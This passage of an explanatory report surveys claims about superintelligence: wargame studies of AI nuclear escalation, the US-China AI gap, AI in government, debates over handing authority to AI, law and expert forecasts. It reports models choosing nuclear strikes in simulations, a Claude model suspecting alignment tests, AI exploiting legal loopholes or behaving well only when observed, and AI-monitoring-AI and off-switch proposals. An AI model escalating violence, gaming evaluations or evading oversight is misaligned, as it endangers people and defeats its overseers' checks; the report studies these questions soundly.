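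At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time, and no model gave in or withdrew. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 always lost to the other two models because it avoided escalation and they took advantage. When there was a deadline, it turned to nuclear weapons and won 75 percent of its games, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

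Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found less extreme behaviour. They asked eight models to make single decisions and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini, the model most likely to choose a strike, did so only 1.9 percent of the time.

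Small risks add up over a long crisis, which explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. With a 1.9 percent chance of a strike at each decision, about 45 percent of such games would include at least one. Payne's set-up probably explains much of the rest, since leaders in some scenarios were warned that their opportunity might not return.

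The advice is also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of escalation questions. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which they cite, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

The results show that a model can be skilled at strategy and still have poor judgment about nuclear war, but they don't show how a superintelligence would behave, because all these models are much weaker than today's best. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper, says there is no way to verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically. A general who can't check a model's advice must either ignore it and lose the advantage or trust it blindly. Seven of the nine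 nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Could intelligence defeat hidden nuclear weapons?

Nuclear states hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can strike back after a surprise attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could use better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and could send millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, among possible superweapons. But the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

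Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. If a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, and the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each launcher were 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 82 percent, which still leaves the attacker nearly one chance in five of losing a city or more.

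Missile defence improves the attacker's odds considerably. If it also stopped 99 percent of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers, and each launcher fired one, the chance that any got through would fall to about 2 percent. Aschenbrenner points to the attack in which Iran launched 300 missiles at Israel and defenders stopped 99 percent of them. But those weapons were slower than intercontinental missiles, and the defenders had warning. A national shield would need thousands of interceptors, which would take years to build, and the rival would see them being built. The rival could respond with more missiles and decoys, or attack before the shield was finished.

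The early nuclear era also gives reason to doubt that a lead in weapons automatically brings dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, even though the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack. American leaders had few bombs at first and did not want another major war. A future government might be less restrained, especially if it thought it could win without losses.

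A dominant state's rivals could not count on its restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 paper, considers how such a state might make its promises believable, for instance by building AI systems or weapons that stop working if it breaks its word. But a false alarm could disarm a state that had kept its word, and a dishonest state might secretly train new AI without the mechanism.

### How long is the American lead?

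The best American models lead Chinese ones by well under a year on average, according to measurements, not by the three years assumed in Amodei's scenario. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the best American ones, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

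In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models in a test of website programming. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* shows that it was much weaker than those models at exploiting software flaws, which matters more in a conflict than website programming. CAISI's preliminary comparison measured this skill with a single test of 41 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to nine months.

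Some analysts state the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage of test scores, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94, the gap is about 3 percent, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

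The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a three-year lead would amount to 42 points. That is more than the gap of about 37 points between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and the best models of November 2026. With a lead of only seven months, weapons research would have to become roughly 35 to 52 times faster to produce an advantage of 20 to 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War.

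A short lead could still become decisive if AI improved explosively. In the fastest of the three growth curves described earlier, with r at 1.5, a country that stays half a unit of time ahead has 2.25 times its rival's ability at time 1, four times at time 1.5 and 36 times at time 1.9. Public comparisons of models also leave out those that companies haven't released, and they measure the quality of one copy, not how many copies a country can run. The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run a much larger "country of geniuses" even if each genius were no better.

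Theft and copying also keep the lead short. Spies can steal a model or the ideas behind it, as Aschenbrenner warned in 2024. A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

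The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But the Trump administration later loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about politics have held up less well than those about computing and energy, partly because he expected governments to tighten security.

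China could have a secret programme, and a country a few months behind may see no need to announce a race. But Rendall and colleagues warn that acting as though the race were certain could help to start one. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should race anyway, because a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. He considers a two-year lead much safer than a two-month lead, but the measured gap is closer to two months.

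### Tests that governments could run

Armed forces could measure much of this in exercises by randomly giving some headquarters the best AI and others none, then comparing how often each group wins against the same opponent. If the advantage grew with each generation of models, Amodei's ten million strategists would look more useful. If it levelled off, better information or more equipment would probably help more.

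A navy could also give an AI system the data an enemy would have and ask it to find the navy's own submarines. Governments would keep the results secret, but outsiders might notice how they responded. A state that no longer trusted its submarines to stay hidden would have reason to build more mobile launchers or keep its missiles ready for immediate launch.

Outsiders can already track weapons production. If AI made factories easy to build, the time from approving a weapon to delivering the thousandth one would fall sharply. CAISI and Epoch could keep measuring the AI gap between countries, using unpublished tests, and report computing power alongside it. The security case would be much stronger if the lead grew from seven months to two years while weapons research visibly sped up.

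Governments can't wait for all the evidence, because a decisive advantage would be obvious only when it was too late to respond. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to a possible war over Taiwan, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend deciding in advance which observable changes should trigger a new plan.

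## How would government change, and who would decide?

A state that uses AI to plan wars could use the same systems to collect taxes and police its own citizens. Predictions about government often mix three separate claims: that superintelligence would make governments far better at administration, that it would shift power between the state, companies and citizens, and that people might, or even should, let it make decisions for them. An agency could get much better at paying benefits without gaining or losing any power. Power could also shift long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

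### What agencies do with AI now

Some governments already draft laws with AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and most of the councillors learned this only afterwards. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the legal scholar Kolt (2026), cites plans to use AI to draft national legislation in the United Arab Emirates and regulations at the US Department of Transportation. Some American federal judges have used AI to research and write opinions, and a few admitted it only after others had found made-up material in their rulings.

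Measured results are scarce and modest. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. But people are bad at estimating how much time they save. In a separate trial, Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings made its staff more productive. Both trials used much weaker AI than today's, so they are poor evidence about agents that could handle a whole case.

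Writing a rule faster doesn't bring it into force much sooner. In a 2009 study, the US Government Accountability Office found that 16 regulations took about four years on average. If drafting takes six months of that, instant drafting would save an eighth of the time. Officials would still have to consult the public, who could use AI to send them far more comments.

AI would probably help more with benefit claims and tax returns, where agencies have fairly clear rules and long queues. But an agency that works faster also makes mistakes faster. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts by assuming that recipients had earned their yearly income evenly over the year. The government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A lack of intelligence was not the main problem, since government lawyers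 had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

### Why rulers might need fewer people

Every ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process files, and enough people to work and pay taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but special forces refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

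Amodei fears that AI could remove this check. In his June 2026 policy essay he points out that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He also expects AI to infer the most private details of citizens' lives from widely available information.

Surveillance on that scale used to require a great many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and some 180,000 informants, together about one for every 60 residents. A state with the same population, 16 million, would need about 1.3 million full-time readers to examine everything its people wrote and said, if each person produced 10,000 words a day. If AI could read a million words for ten cents, the same job would cost $16,000 a day.

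Kolt adds that AI could let governments punish even the smallest offences, most of which they now miss. That would leave little room for civil disobedience, and people who wanted to challenge a law in court might be penalised before a judge heard them. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies' profits and little from wages would also have less reason to keep workers content.

Cheap models that read messages and drones that fly themselves would be enough for much of this, and none of it requires a superintelligence. The danger could therefore be real even if the companies' forecasts are wrong. For now, though, automated forces depend on mechanics, power-station staff and chip makers, who can also refuse to cooperate.

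### Amodei's safeguards

Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts, legislatures and senior officers, through an off switch, through training, or both. He also proposes three protections for people at home:

- a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against Americans, including by the police
- an end to the practice of buying personal data in bulk from private companies for surveillance, which American law allows
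- a right for anyone who faces government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, to use AI at least as capable as the government's

The right to equally capable AI is the most original of these, but giving citizens the same models as the government would not put them on equal terms. A tax authority that runs 10,000 copies of a model on a case will probably find more than a taxpayer who can afford to run only one. Citizens would also need a budget for computing power, much as poor defendants need legal aid.

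The weapons rules have a different weakness, which is that a leader trying to seize power will ignore a ban. The safeguards therefore have to be built into the machines and work without that leader's consent. An off switch controlled by a judge might work, if nobody can disconnect it. Training might also work, but no company can yet train a model reliably enough.

Amodei doesn't trust companies with this power either, and recalls that Britain's East India Company came to act like a state. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission, and he wants the industry to explore stronger checks.

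### Putting AI in everybody's hands

Zuckerberg proposes to counter concentrated power by spreading AI as widely as possible. He told Axios that putting the technology "in everybody's hands" would empower individuals and provide checks and balances. Meta plans to offer free or affordable access, auction computing power to paying users, and resume releasing some models that anyone can download. It also promises a private mode for personal agents that even Meta cannot see into, which would hinder the kind of surveillance Amodei fears. The auction would do less to spread power, because private citizens will seldom be the highest bidders.

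Wide distribution also gives dangerous people powerful tools. If three billion people had a highly capable agent and one in ten million of them wanted to commit mass murder, that would be 300 people. Zuckerberg thinks broad access can solve many problems, including cybersecurity, because defenders get the same tools as attackers. He makes an exception for biological threats, where he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate how companies deploy advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner.

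That is a large exception for someone who expects people to work as "personal biologists". Amodei considers severe biological risks much harder to manage than cyberattacks because the attacker has a strong advantage. A software fix can reach millions of computers in days, but even the Covid-19 vaccine, which was unusually fast, took 11 months after it was designed. Altman, who also wants AI in as many hands as possible, conceded in April that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Societies may therefore need to spread some abilities widely and restrict others, and someone would have to decide which.

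### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

People who argue for giving AI control often start with self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars would prevent 80 percent of those deaths, insisting on human drivers would lead to 32,000 avoidable deaths a year. If AI could prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control would seem just as hard to defend.

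Mills cited several of Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei told *The New York Times* that people would want to leave decisions to AI when lives or safety were at stake. His 2024 essay described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what they thought was worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

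Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He rejects AI that governs, as he rejects dictatorship, because people would lose their right to govern themselves, even if a single ruler could decide more efficiently. He also thinks recursive self-improvement may need limits, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

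His rivals say much the same. Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestricted self-improvement. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

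The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September and that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his public statements over the years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks covers cars and drugs but not the 2024 passage, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered that passage as one possible future, so it is weak evidence of what he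 wants.

Some writers defend handing control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Such an AI would want what is good for people and know better than they do how to get it. Teslo objects that nobody has explained how people could establish that an AI is fully aligned, or how most of humanity would consent.

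Recent tests support the objection about proof. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Better tests might solve this problem, but passing them would not mean that people had consented. People can reasonably want to make their own decisions even when someone else would make better ones, just as most adults don't want their parents to decide for them.

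A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry silently agrees that machines will take control of governments and companies. He told a Harvard audience that people hold this view because they think the takeover is "inevitable", not because they think it would be good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

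Suppose an agency's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 208 full-time staff. A minister short of money might hire two people to check 1 percent and still truthfully say that people supervise the system.

Mowshowitz opposes handing control to AI, but he thinks the companies have no stable plan for avoiding it. The only better course he knows of is not to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in charge by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects to the whole project because nobody voted for it. Elected governments could stop the companies and have not done so, but their inaction is only weak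 consent to a project this large.

### What the law would have to change

Even without a handover, AI agents would become part of the legal system. Kolt expects them to take actions the law covers, to use the law by signing contracts or going to court, and eventually to help write and enforce it.

Laws work partly because people fear punishment. An AI agent may not care about a fine, and people might be unable to switch off a system far more capable than they are. Kolt therefore draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought people in a healthy legal system treat the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than just trying to avoid penalties. If an AI without that attitude were told to make as much profit as it legally could, it might obey the wording of every rule and still find loopholes that nobody else understood. But researchers do not know how to give an AI this attitude,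 or how to tell whether an AI has it or only behaves well when observed.

Many laws also assume that the wrongdoer is a person. Negligence depends on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Lawmakers could define a "reasonable robot", or require developers to build agents that avoid any act that would be illegal for a person. The second option needs less new law, but billions of agents could still do serious harm through small acts that are each legal. Kolt notes that courts have faced similar problems with companies for centuries, with mixed success.

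Laws that AI writes raise harder problems. People can obey a law only if they can find out what it is, understand it and do what it requires. AI could rewrite rules faster than anyone could learn them, or demand precautions that no person could take. An AI agent that drafts or enforces rules for AI agents could also treat itself leniently. Claude models have already helped write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, at the invitation of Anthropic's staff.

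Because only a few companies make the best models, a legislature and a court might well use the same one. A judge who relies on the model that drafted a law is a poor check on that law, because the same errors and values could affect both the drafting and the ruling. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring each branch to use a different model, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

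Some scholars want to give AI agents legal rights, partly because agents that can own property and make contracts would have more reason to cooperate with people. Kolt warns that companies have used similar rights to influence the laws that govern them.

### How governments have responded

Governments have begun to act on the companies' forecast, but that is not evidence that it is right. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build intelligent "fifth-generation" computers. Britain and the United States started their own large computing programmes the following year, partly in response. The Japanese project then missed its most ambitious goals. A government can also sensibly prepare for an event it considers unlikely, such as a flood.

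The main American response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, which they and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

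On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI of any kind "Super Intelligence." The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. An agency may now use the term for software that sorts its mail, so a federal document that uses it doesn't show that officials expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything.

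Trump's statements on AI have been mixed. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Europe regulates AI by computing power, so it doesn't have to define superintelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Britain has put more effort into testing models itself, through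 the AI Security Institute.

In the US Congress, members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

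- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others.

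Anthropic has circulated a bill too, which Politico published in October. In June, Amodei had asked for regulation modelled on aviation safety, with testing by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. The leaked draft was weaker, as evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

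Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the draft this month, they would begin in June 2028. In June 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted another year or two, so it could arrive before the measures took effect.

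## How strongly do experts believe these claims?

Experts believe fairly strongly that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, but they disagree by decades about when. Amodei thinks powerful AI may be a year or two away, while most experts who have answered surveys expect comparable systems much later. The timing matters because Congress could safely take 18 months to put a law into effect if powerful AI were decades away. There is much less survey evidence about whether experts expect AI to then transform fields such as medicine, and hardly any about war.

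### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In October 2023 the group wrote to people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined their answers into one forecast. It gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That ability is closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

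A year earlier, the answer to the same question was 2060. Nearly all the questions were identical in the two years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so different wording can't explain the 13-year shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which probably explains much of it.

People who expect dramatic progress may be more willing to answer such a survey. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes some kinds of bias less likely. But 85 percent of the researchers contacted did not respond, and their views are unknown.

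The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is not necessarily a rejection of the companies' forecasts, because a researcher can believe that today's methods will fail and still expect someone to invent better ones by 2047. What counts as a "current approach" also changes as companies change how they train models.

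### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when machines could do every human occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two answers contradict each other, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

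In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time that deployment takes, but AI Impacts told respondents to think about what was feasible and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation is that those who forecast full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have reminded them how much would have to go right. Either way, someone could quote the same survey to show that machines will surpass everyone by the middle of the century or that they won't do so in the lifetime of anyone now working.

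Smaller changes in how a question is worded also affect forecasts. A researcher can ask in what year the chance of reaching a milestone will hit 50 percent, or how likely the milestone is within 20 years. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can move the predicted date by 10 to 15 years.

The method of combining answers also affects the result. AI Impacts asks each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fits a curve to each person's answers, and then merges the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the merging require judgement. For example, suppose five researchers put the chance of some event by 2047 at 90, 80, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The average is 46 percent, but the median is 30 percent.

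### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey the same people over time. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They answer new questions about once a month.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median expert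 gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, which has an 80 percent chance of happening. Since the chance of arrival by 2050 is 50 percent under that assumption, the overall chance by then is 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent around 2057. By the same rough arithmetic, the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent, which is well below what the companies predict but high enough for a government to take seriously.

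Panel members were also forecasting each other's opinions, because they had to say whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Anyone who expected colleagues to keep demanding more of a system before calling it AGI should therefore have given a later date.

A similar question led to a mistake in LEAP's first results. The institute had asked what share of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came, but in 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by then. Suppose everyone thinks rapid progress has a 30 percent chance, and that nearly all members would choose the label if rapid progress happened and almost none if it didn't. A member who reports the most likely result will answer close to zero, while one who averages the possibilities will answer about 30. After readers objected, the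 institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Who expects it soon

The table puts the main estimates in order of date. Each forecaster uses a somewhat different definition.

| Who | When they made the forecast | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |
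| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 or 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Superforecasters in LEAP | April and May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
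| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Experts in LEAP | April and May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Definitions explain some of the spread. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and that these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. But Hassabis's definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is at least as demanding as LEAP's, so definitions don't explain why he expects AGI about 20 years sooner.

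People inside the companies may be better informed, since they use unreleased models. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job at an AI company or attend a meeting about existential risk. And a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to predict an early date.

Interviews show the same divide among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. With only 25 participants, the interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

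Evidence about what ordinary company staff believe comes mainly from signatures. So far, 1,171 employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories are probably sincere, since asking for the means to slow down is unlikely to help promote their employers' shares. But employees who disagreed had no way to say so, so the letter can't show what proportion of staff believe its claim.

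The AI Futures Project's forecast has moved the most. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. That is a lot to base on one estimate, especially as METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate.

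LEAP's members made their forecasts before METR published its study and before most of the year's mathematical results, so they may now expect AGI sooner. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

### What experts expect AI to change

LEAP measures expected impact with the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24 percent chance of being at level 9, and an 11 percent chance of being at level 10.

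Experts think the most likely outcome is the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI matters about as much as electricity. Hassabis's prediction that AI will have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution would belong at level 9 or 10, and experts gave those two levels a combined chance of about one in three.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers offers some support for the companies' claims about science and technology. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would advance more than ten times as fast. But few AI researchers have run a clinical trial or built a factory, so their answers are weaker evidence about those fields than about AI.

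The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Amodei has gone further, suggesting that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. The best evidence on economic growth is the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050 even if AI progress was rapid.

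There is very little evidence of what experts believe about superintelligence and war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) describes what foreign policy experts expect by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, though nearly all thought that governments were failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) covers a survey about people losing control of AI. Nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. Neither survey shows how many experts believe that a lead in superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest.

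LEAP includes further questions about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares a slow-progress future, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, with one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of people | 1 percent | 5 percent |
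| The same by 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If progress is rapid, the median expert also sees about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who expect AI to be very powerful therefore tend to expect both large benefits and large dangers. Company leaders often do too. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

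### What the public thinks

The public is less optimistic than experts about AI's effects and expects slower progress. In LEAP, 42 percent of the public thought AI's effect on America over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters. The public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

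In an October poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about its use in science.

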